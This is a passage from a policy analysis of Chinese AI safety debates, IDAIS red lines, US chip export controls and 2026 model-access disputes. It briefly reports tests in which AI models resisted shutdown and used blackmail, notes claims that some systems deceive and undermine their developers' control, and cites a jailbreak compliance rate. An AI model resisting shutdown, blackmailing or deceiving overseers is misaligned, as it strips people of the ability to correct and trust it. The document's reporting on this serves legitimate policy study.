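CAICT ranks loss of control below a chatbot that leaks data, so severity alone clearly does not determine the order. The order also does not seem to come from simply multiplying severity by likelihood. If loss of control were a million times as harmful as a data leak and 10,000 times less likely, its expected harm would still be 100 times as great. CAICT's order makes sense only if loss of control is far less likely than that, or if likelihood and maturity count for much more than they would in a multiplication.

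There is a practical case for counting maturity, since a regulator can write rules for hospital chatbots now but can't inspect an AGI that does not exist. CAICT was ranking what to govern first rather than what would be worst, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The method's weakness is its reliance on forecasts. In PACEbench, a late-2025 study, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models on simulated cyberattacks. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice. By April 2026 Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists were writing that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. These were different systems, so the PACEbench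 result may have been correct at the time, but a priority based on it would have been out of date within months. CAICT acknowledged part of the problem in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate report from January, where it wrote that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons.

CAICT's tests show that it treats AI-generated attack code as an urgent risk. When it examined 15 Chinese coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about those dangers in July.

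The January report has a similar emphasis. CAICT describes a worldwide shift of attention from "macro" risks to problems that hold back industrial use. But it also reports experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of a test scenario. Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that the four authors had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. So people close to those ministries know the evidence that worries Yao but still give other problems priority.

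### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Scientists, policy scholars and former officials attend these Track II meetings and sign as individuals. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that Chinese participation grew quickly after the opening meeting.

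| Dialogue | Signers based in China | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Registration of models above a capability threshold, open-source copies included; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 24 | Five specific red lines; access to world markets only under rules that pass an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 of 31 | Emergency preparedness agreements; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
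| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Evidence of deception in existing models; verifiable red lines; "safe-by-design" research |
| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them | Priorities against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing signers included Zeng, Xue, Huang Tiejun and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Two came from major developers: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

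1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

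The other four bans depend on the ban on deception, because inspectors cannot enforce them if a system can hide its abilities. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" do not set exact thresholds. The signers wanted scientists to develop ways to measure these thresholds before any system came close to them.

In Venice they turned to enforcement, proposing that developers show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines, while an international body set standards for checking. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that countries could make market access depend on compliance. In Shanghai the signers no longer treated the danger as wholly in the future, writing that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The two signers from CAICT were Wei Kai and Hu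 Naying.

The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Its signers expected people with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signers mention loss of control only near the end, where they say cyberattacks should serve as a warning about it and other wider risks. The focus on cyberattacks makes agreement between governments easier to imagine, because neither China nor the United States wants criminals to shut down its hospitals.

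After the Beijing dialogue, participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the officials as enthusiastic, but it was published by the co-organiser FAR.AI, which has an interest in reporting a good reception.

The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 is the clearest technical parallel to the Beijing red lines. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory used it to assess 18 models. It overlaps heavily with the Beijing list, though Western companies' frameworks could also explain the overlap. No government has adopted the Beijing red lines as law, and in London the signers were still asking for a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

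### Are the warnings meant for foreign ears?

Some Americans doubt that China has a serious debate about AI risk. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". Another theory is that Chinese experts discuss the risks only to persuade foreigners that China is responsible.

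The quotations that circulate in English make this theory easier to believe. Most of the statements in MIRI's collection come from UN briefings, the World Economic Forum, international conferences and the panel with Sanders, where speakers have a reason to sound cooperative.

Logogram replies that most of its sources are in Chinese, and that many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, on local platforms, with no promotion abroad. It adds that if these were propaganda for foreigners, the propaganda would be "incredibly incompetently executed". Huang Tiejun wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, when few foreigners were looking for Chinese views on AI safety.

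Other Chinese-language writing supports the reply. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, used an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor in a Chinese policy journal and called for safety thresholds and planning for the worst case. Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend development of AI that threatens human survival. The English version of the Oxford statement says AI "may pose an existential risk", while the Chinese version says that it will (将).

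All this is good evidence that the warnings are not meant only for foreigners. It is weaker evidence of what the speakers believe, because they could have other motives even when addressing a Chinese audience. Experts generally avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. Logogram also suggests that some may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow.

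What people spend and risk is a better test of sincerity. Zhou Bowen's laboratory pays researchers to look for dangerous capabilities in models, including Chinese ones, and that spending suggests the aim is not just to impress foreigners. BAAI's output is small, so Huang's warnings are a less convincing guide to his institute's priorities, although he may have held these views for longer than Zhou.

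Chinese scientists could be sincere about the danger and still have little effect on the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China was speaking more concretely about catastrophic risk while investing heavily in AI development. Together, these sources suggest that a foreign government should treat an expert's warning as that expert's own view until officials act on it.

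### Who has the ear of policymakers

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, has had the most direct known access to China's leaders. He briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. He added that rushing to deploy AI might give companies or countries a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before that speech. The speech does not show what he told the Politburo.

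Zhou Bowen's influence is easier to trace. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, an official at a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, praised Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety. Zhou also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, where he can help turn his ideas into standards. CAICT has a comparable role through its model tests and its work for the industry ministry, so its ranking may matter more in practice than a stronger warning from a more famous scientist.

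Yao, Zeng and Xue have prestige and good access, including through their roles in CnAISDA. In July 2025, Yao joined the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's Party secretary, a Politburo member. The official account of the meeting mentions balancing development with safety but not which risks they discussed.

Zeng's experience at the World Internet Conference shows how officials can fail to take up experts' concerns. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the conference on dangers to "even human survival". It proposed emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The CAC organises the conference, so the report could well reach its officials. But official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

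By July 2026, Xi Jinping was also using this language. He called for AI to remain under human control and told WAIC that countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". His remarks are consistent with years of lobbying by scientists but do not prove that the lobbying caused them.

### Self-improving AI and open models in 2026

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Tse described it as a minor concern among Chinese developers, but some have since begun treating it as an engineering goal. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, told a Beijing technology forum in March 2026 that self-evolving AI was coming sooner than the three to five years she had expected, according to SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*. The trade site also reports work on self-improving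 AI at MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tsinghua, some of it aimed at getting more out of scarce chips.

Using AI to develop its successors makes it harder to apply the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval and assistance. A company that tells a model to optimise its successor's code can argue that it has not crossed the line, because it approved the work. That approval means less, however, if engineers accept thousands of changes they have not read. Self-improvement could also weaken part of the reasoning behind CAICT's ranking, which gave loss of control a lower priority partly because the technology was immature.

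Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. The London signers, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models. For biological risks, they proposed removing dangerous material from the training data so that models would have less dangerous knowledge even if users removed their safeguards. They expected this to slow the spread of such capabilities but did not consider it a lasting solution.

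Other Chinese experts share the concern about modified models. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warned in 2025 that models without their safety training could make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. CAICT's January report gives the more ordinary example of KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that users could install in under five minutes. Ding cites an analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming, so ease of access alone is weak evidence of how much harm they can do.

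Officials have so far been less cautious than the London signers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models spread Chinese technology and win goodwill abroad, which gives the government a reason to tolerate some danger. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may nevertheless introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) for them. If the tiers were based on capability, the government could restrict the most dangerous models and leave the rest open.

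## US chip export controls and the dispute over calling them AI safety

US chip controls limit the hardware that Chinese developers can train on, so they act earlier than tiered rules for open-weight models, which would apply after training. Americans who count these controls as AI safety argue that a developer with fewer chips is less likely to build something dangerous. Critics think the label is wrong and that using it damages the cause of AI safety in China.

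### The chip rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The October 2022 rule cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from equipment for making them. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, explains its legal basis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. In 2020, the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories used American technology. The Biden administration applied the same reasoning to all of China for certain types of chip. Because every advanced chip factory depends on American technology, the rule also covers chips that no American company designed or made.

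The public reasons for the rule were largely military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, describes them as based on links between China's civilian companies and its army, and on supercomputers that could model weapons. McGuire recalls that the rule, issued a month before ChatGPT came out, had a broader aim. He and his colleagues thought models would likely keep improving as developers used more compute. They wanted the largest possible lead over China in whatever followed, including military planning, cyber operations and economic growth.

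Nvidia then sold China modified chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 790,000 of them among China's AI chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the performance thresholds to cover these chips, saying it wanted to close loopholes in the first rule. Further controls in December 2024 restricted more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies.

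The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it also controlled the weights of certain AI models. McGuire says its purpose was to ensure that data centres abroad were not covert fronts for Chinese companies. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

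In April 2025 the administration had already blocked the H20, which Nvidia had also designed to comply with the earlier rules. The H20 is useful for inference (running a trained model), and the Cairo Review essay says the US government saw the chip as the last hardware chokepoint. The administration reversed the ban in July. Phenomenal World (2025) credits personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if China had none.

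The next reversal concerned a much stronger chip, the H200. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to sell it to China, and the government approved limited exports in January 2026, the news site Domino Theory reports. The government kept its limits on more advanced designs such as the B30A. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Washington put a 25% tariff on the H200s. McGuire, who opposed the sales, called the administration's policy "incoherent" and believed when he spoke in 2026 that no H200s had yet reached China.

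The November 2026 rule covers remote access. McGuire had pointed out that nothing stopped a company like DeepSeek from training its next model entirely on an American cloud service. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. According to CSIS, one of the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips at the time of its paper.

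The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same document formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from circumventing existing limits through third countries. The bureau now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", but the only danger it named in its announcement was to US national security.

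Worries about AI itself still played a part in the controls. The Cairo Review essay traces the controls partly to AI alignment researchers, who popularised the idea of compute as a point of control. It argues that around 2021 and 2022, a general concern about misuse of advanced AI narrowed into a concern about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also finds that the Biden-era limits came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief leads to worry about which country wins, whereas fear of losing control of AI would apply whoever won.

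### The safety case for limiting chips

One argument for treating the controls as safety policy is that fewer groups able to build very powerful models means fewer chances of disaster, since each group may misuse its model, lose control of it or let someone steal it. The risk also depends on how careful each group is. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, argues that Chinese developers have weaker safeguards. It cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

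Open-weight models weaken this part of the argument, because a single developer with enough chips can release a model for anyone to download. Mallaby cites a large cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI cut off the attackers' access, which no developer can do once people have downloaded a model. The example is a good reason to limit the release of powerful open models, but chip controls do not limit their release in China or anywhere else. McGuire agreed that limits on open models were a worthwhile aim but warned that they could conflict with American free speech law.

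Supporters also argue that an American lead leaves time for caution. Anthropic writes that if Chinese and American companies are level, both will feel pressure to release models before taking sensible precautions, and both governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It estimates the American lead at several months or more, and thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

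A lead gives companies the chance to be careful, but they may use it for something else. American developers also compete with one another, and a rule that slows DeepSeek does not ease the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. The Cairo Review essay cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei's later position is consistent with that warning if a lopsided race is safer than a close one. The essay argues the opposite, that the attempt to hold China back makes the race dangerous.

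The remaining argument is that Washington should use its advantage as leverage and give it up only as part of an agreement, because a country that expects to win a race has little reason to accept limits on it. States do not usually scrap their weapons before an arms control treaty. Anthropic makes a related point, calling a lead a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states.

Export controls can serve as leverage over Beijing only if Washington is willing to end them. This conflicts with McGuire's position that the largest possible lead over China should be the "enduring US policy". If Washington will never sell the best chips, Beijing cannot obtain them by signing an agreement, so the controls give it no reason to sign one.

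### Zilan Qian's objection and a reply

In an essay called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian argues that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who merge the two hinder safety work in China and elsewhere. Her evidence includes encounters with American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on the controls or assumed that those people would support it. She asks why anyone would so naturally expect a person from China to help. She also cites a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a response in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, sets out her argument and disputes it.

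According to the reply, these researchers reasoned that everyone wants to reduce existential risk, that the spread of powerful AI increases it, and that everyone should therefore welcome a policy that limits the spread. The reply's author thinks this reasoning is flawed because it ignores who gets to keep the technology. People may agree that powerful AI is safer in fewer hands and still disagree about whose. The author thinks this explains why the controls cause resentment, but that the controls still make the world safer.

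The two writers agree that export controls create winners and losers, and that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with the controls. The reply calls Qian's advice to American researchers "fantastic" and adds that chip experts should spend time in China before designing policies against it.

They disagree about whether resentment of the controls spreads to other safety work. The reply concedes that the controls hamper engagement "in some ways" but argues that different people usually work on controls and on engagement. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while METR and Concordia AI lead on engagement. The reply argues that Chinese researchers can trust an organisation that has nothing to do with chips. It also notes that some cooperation on safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force, and calls it condescending to think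 that Chinese companies would do nothing about safety without Western help.

This division of labour is plausible for non-profit groups, but it has since broken down in government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the planned US–China talks on AI in May 2026. Six months later, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. Chinese officials who discuss safety with the Treasury are therefore now dealing with a department that helped write the latest chip restriction.

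The definition of safety is another difficulty. In the reply, Qian's critic wants "AI safety" to cover human rights abuses as well as accidents and loss of control, and hopes the controls will hinder surveillance and the protection of authoritarian regimes. By that definition, the Chinese government is one of the dangers, so no Chinese official could endorse the policy. The narrower case, about machines that nobody can control, concerns a danger to both countries. Qian's objection is therefore strongest against her critic's broad definition.

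The reply is less committed to the existing rules than its title suggests. According to the reply, there was no apparent safety reason to hold back Chinese frontier models, because frontier models seemed well below a dangerous level. It proposed ending chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent compute widely through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous uses. McGuire similarly points out that an American cloud provider can cut off a customer, while nobody can take back an exported chip. The November 2026 rule restricts the cloud access that this compromise depended on.

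The assumption that frontier models are not yet dangerous has also become harder to defend. In its paper, Anthropic cites the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, and argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model earlier, the Party would have had it first. Supporters of the controls can now cite a more concrete danger, but it again comes from a hostile government rather than from an AI system out of control.

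### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the controls

Chinese officials object to the controls as economic and political pressure. On 17 November 2026, the day after the US government filed the remote-access rule, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning that Washington applies its own law to other countries' business. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States had "overstretched" the concept of national security to hold back China's technology industries.

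The Commerce Ministry responded similarly on the same day but added a threat. In the English version given in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry says that the rule departs from the consensus between the two presidents and that China will take countermeasures if Washington insists on "going its own way". The ministry also asked for a return to consultation. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump, when both governments had reason to speak for effect.

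Neither ministry mentioned AI safety. The Commerce Ministry used the word *anquan* twice in its Chinese text, first to accuse the United States of overextending "national security" (国家安全) and then to promise to defend China's own "sovereignty, security and development interests". Beijing thus accepts *anquan* as a reason for state action but disputes America's use of it. The minister of state security and TC260 went further earlier in 2026 by listing foreign technology controls among the risks of AI. Even they did not say that American safety research was a cover for the chip limits, the suspicion that most concerns critics of the "AI safety" label.

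Some Chinese scholars criticise the American approach but still want to cooperate. One is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre CISS. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) discusses a US congressional committee's report on Chinese AI. She writes that beliefs like the committee's, "whether fully substantiated or not", lead Washington to treat AI competition less as a matter of innovation and more as one of national security. She also warns that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Twelve days later, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) regretted the American talk of "winning the AI race" and called safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation was still possible.

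After Washington expanded its export controls on 29 September 2025, China answered in October with measures that many Americans saw as a disproportionate escalation. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* presents an argument by Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, that China was responding in kind. His argument is about trade and would apply equally to restrictions on cars or medicines.

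Chinese companies talk about the controls mainly as a chip shortage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more confident when he met Mallaby, and spoke at length about how a data centre could make up for weaker chips by combining more of them. Neither was discussing safety, and their commercial interests differ because Huawei sells chips and the cloud provider needs to buy them.

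McGuire says that Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and would therefore distrust any American offer to manage AI together. Mallaby met with Chinese academics and company leaders and found a lively debate about aligning AI with human intentions, and more openness to governance than McGuire's account implies. Both may be right about the people they met, since McGuire dealt with the Chinese state and Mallaby mostly with researchers and executives.

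### Have the controls slowed Chinese safety work?

The Cairo Review essay makes the strongest causal claim, that US policy "has blocked" progress towards international rules on AI safety. If tighter controls made China withdraw from safety work, some sign of it should appear in the months after each change. The table compares changes in US chip policy with Chinese safety steps in the same period.

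| Period | US chip policy | Chinese safety steps |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tighter: thresholds now cover the A800 and H800 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration; Chinese scientists sign the first IDAIS statement |
| December 2024 | Tighter: more tools and companies | 17 companies sign safety commitments |
| January–March 2025 | Tighter: Diffusion Rule | Warning against unrestrained AI competition at Davos; launch of CnAISDA; release of new generative AI standards |
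| July 2025 | Looser: H20 ban reversed | Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework; CAICT's test results for 15 models |
| December 2025–March 2026 | Looser: H200 sales approved | CAICT's report on safety governance; TC260's working group on AI safety |
| November 2026 | Tighter: remote access | Too early to tell |

China took AI safety steps both after export controls were tightened and after they were loosened, and no pause is visible after any of the restrictions. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, August 2024) describes safety as rising on Beijing's list of priorities almost two years after the first controls, though still closely tied to geopolitical competition. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that controls stop Chinese safety work.

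This does not show that the controls do no harm. Most of these steps were in preparation long before the US measures that preceded them. According to China Media Project, work on the standards released in March 2025 had begun by February 2024. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before any chip controls of this kind existed. A project that takes a year or more to prepare will probably go ahead in the month after a new restriction, whatever its organisers think of Washington. Any damage might appear much later, in projects that are never started.

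A comparison of the years before and after October 2022 is also unlikely to show what effect the export controls had. ChatGPT was released a month after the first rule and made generative AI an urgent subject for regulators everywhere, which would hide almost any change the controls caused.

Domestic politics also drives much of Chinese companies' safety work. According to Lawfare, the generative AI registration system requires companies to document where their training data came from and to file emergency plans for when a model produces forbidden output. The Party would want those rules with or without access to American chips. A count of safety measures therefore includes both work that depends on international goodwill and work that would happen without it.

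Even a clear safety statement can be partly a response to the controls. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in the same month as the Diffusion Rule. The official may have been worried about the effect of a race on safety, about American efforts to win it, or about both, and a listener could not tell which.

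The most direct evidence of the label's effect, as distinct from the effect of the rules, is the reception of Amodei, who argues for both AI safety and chip controls. Chinese technology media have treated his safety writing with sympathy, which suggests that readers can take a warning seriously even if its author wants to deny their country chips. But AI Frontiers found that Chinese outlets often remove the most provocative passages. Wall Street News, a financial news provider, translated almost all of his January 2026 essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Many readers have therefore seen the safety argument without the politics, so their sympathy is weak evidence of how they would react to the two together.

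Qian's experiences show that some Americans have been tactless and that at least one Chinese researcher has found it off-putting, but not how common that reaction is or whether it has led anyone to abandon a safety project. The success stories in the reply are also limited evidence, because cooperation might have gone further without the controls.

The claim that linking chip controls to AI safety harms safety in China is plausible but unproven. Researchers could collect better evidence by asking Chinese safety specialists whether they have declined a meeting, a visit or a joint paper because of the controls, and whether it matters that Americans call the controls safety policy. In an experiment, they could also show similar groups of Chinese readers the same safety proposal, with and without a sentence on chip limits.

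### The May 2026 dispute over trading chips for safety

On 6 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, and American experts began to argue about how the talks should affect the export controls. Domino Theory describes one camp that wanted to keep or tighten the controls and another that wanted to loosen them.

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought China saw the American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He recommended a narrow dialogue on safety together with tighter controls. The United States could then develop the AI rules it thought best and push China to adopt them. In a paper published a week after the report, Anthropic also favoured dialogue and said it was most likely to succeed when the United States had a large advantage.

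Bessent made the same point about the talks. In remarks to CNBC quoted by Domino Theory, he doubted that the discussions would be the same if China had the lead. He did not say how much of the American lead he credited to export controls. China could also have joined the talks either because it was behind or because it feared what criminals might do with AI, the subject Bessent wanted to discuss, and his remark is consistent with both explanations.

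Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argued that Anthropic wanted both deeper engagement on safety and "sharper competitive denial" but had not explained how the first could continue alongside the second. He expected that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical dialogue harder. His objection is partly to the tone, and a government could in principle keep the same chip limits while describing them less offensively. In its November statements, however, Beijing objected to the limits themselves.

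Mallaby wanted Washington to consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He had supported them in a Washington Post essay when they were new, but began to have doubts after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. By 2026 he called them "an act of aggression" that had not prevented China from building powerful AI, and therefore something America could compromise on.

In the podcast he also argues that American officials in 2022 had to choose whether to worry most about China or about terrorists and rogue states, because a country that loses access to chips will not help to police their spread. He says an early offer to manage the technology jointly might have made China a partner against everyone else. McGuire replies that officials considered this and rejected it, because they thought joint management would be much riskier than a large American lead and did not believe China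 would cooperate in good faith.

McGuire does not rule out cooperation between rivals. He points to permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States quietly cooperated with Russia on them despite their hostility, because each wanted to keep the other's weapons out of the wrong hands. The precedent suggests that governments can share a safety technique without settling their larger dispute. It does not show that a lead helps, since each side gained from the other's locks regardless of the balance of weapons.

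How much China would concede for access to chips depends on how well the controls work, which creates a problem for both camps. If the controls hardly slow China down, as Mallaby suspects, the United States would lose little by lifting them, but China would also gain little and might offer little in return. If they slow it down a great deal, as McGuire believes, lifting them could secure a serious agreement, but he does not want to make that concession. Chatham House thinks the controls are losing value because smuggling is widespread and developers are learning to do more with less compute, which would be a reason for the United States to bargain soon.

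### Which claims can be checked

The claim that the controls leave China short of compute has the best support. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, most of them less powerful. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign cloud services, so it probably understates the compute available to Chinese developers. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Anthropic uses the same figure, probably from the same analysis, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

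The effect on models is less certain. Mallaby puts Chinese developers three to six months behind. CSIS explains that they could stay this close with a third of the chips because a country only needs enough chips in one place for one leading developer, and China could already match a cluster of 100,000. CSIS expects this to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips. McGuire likewise says that the controls hurt more each year as training grows, so China's good models in 2025 do not refute him. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough domestic compute for a frontier training run of reasonable length. If Chinese companies using domestic chips are still only a few months behind then, his case will look much weaker.

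Researchers could also test whether a lead makes developers more careful. They could compare how long companies test their models, and how often they delay a release, when rivals are close and when rivals are far behind. Anthropic's paper describes what companies are "likely to feel" in a close race but offers no such comparison. The premise that a lead makes developers more careful most needs evidence because it connects chip policy to safety in the narrow sense.

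Observers can study how the November 2026 rule affects cooperation because its date is known and several joint projects were already under way. They can record which meetings, visits and shared tests go ahead in the following year, and ask the organisers of the others why they did not. A few cancellations would not be conclusive, since Beijing may cancel something to show displeasure and quietly resume it later.

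To find out whether China would accept safety commitments in return for chips, Washington would have to make a specific offer, such as a set number of H200s in exchange for access to safety test results. When it eased the limits on the H200, it asked for a 25% tariff rather than safety commitments.

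## Disputes over access to AI models in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments, which already restricted the hardware a rival needs to build AI models, also began to restrict which models people abroad can use, copy or buy. The United States never enforced the Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights, so its first export control on a model to take effect came in June 2026 and applied to Anthropic's Mythos.

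### Mythos and the June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected partners only, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Such a model helps defenders repair flaws in their software and helps attackers exploit them, so the partners gained a head start. Whether Anthropic acted out of caution or rivalry made little practical difference to a Chinese bank or power company without access.

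China reportedly asked for access to Mythos and did not get it. This is the least certain part of the dispute. Two accounts of the dispute, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), do not mention such a request. Even if China did ask, a refusal would be weak evidence of motive, since a company would have refused whether it was worried about cyberattacks or protecting its lead.

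The June order is much better documented. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, so such a ban could keep many engineers from using their own company's models.

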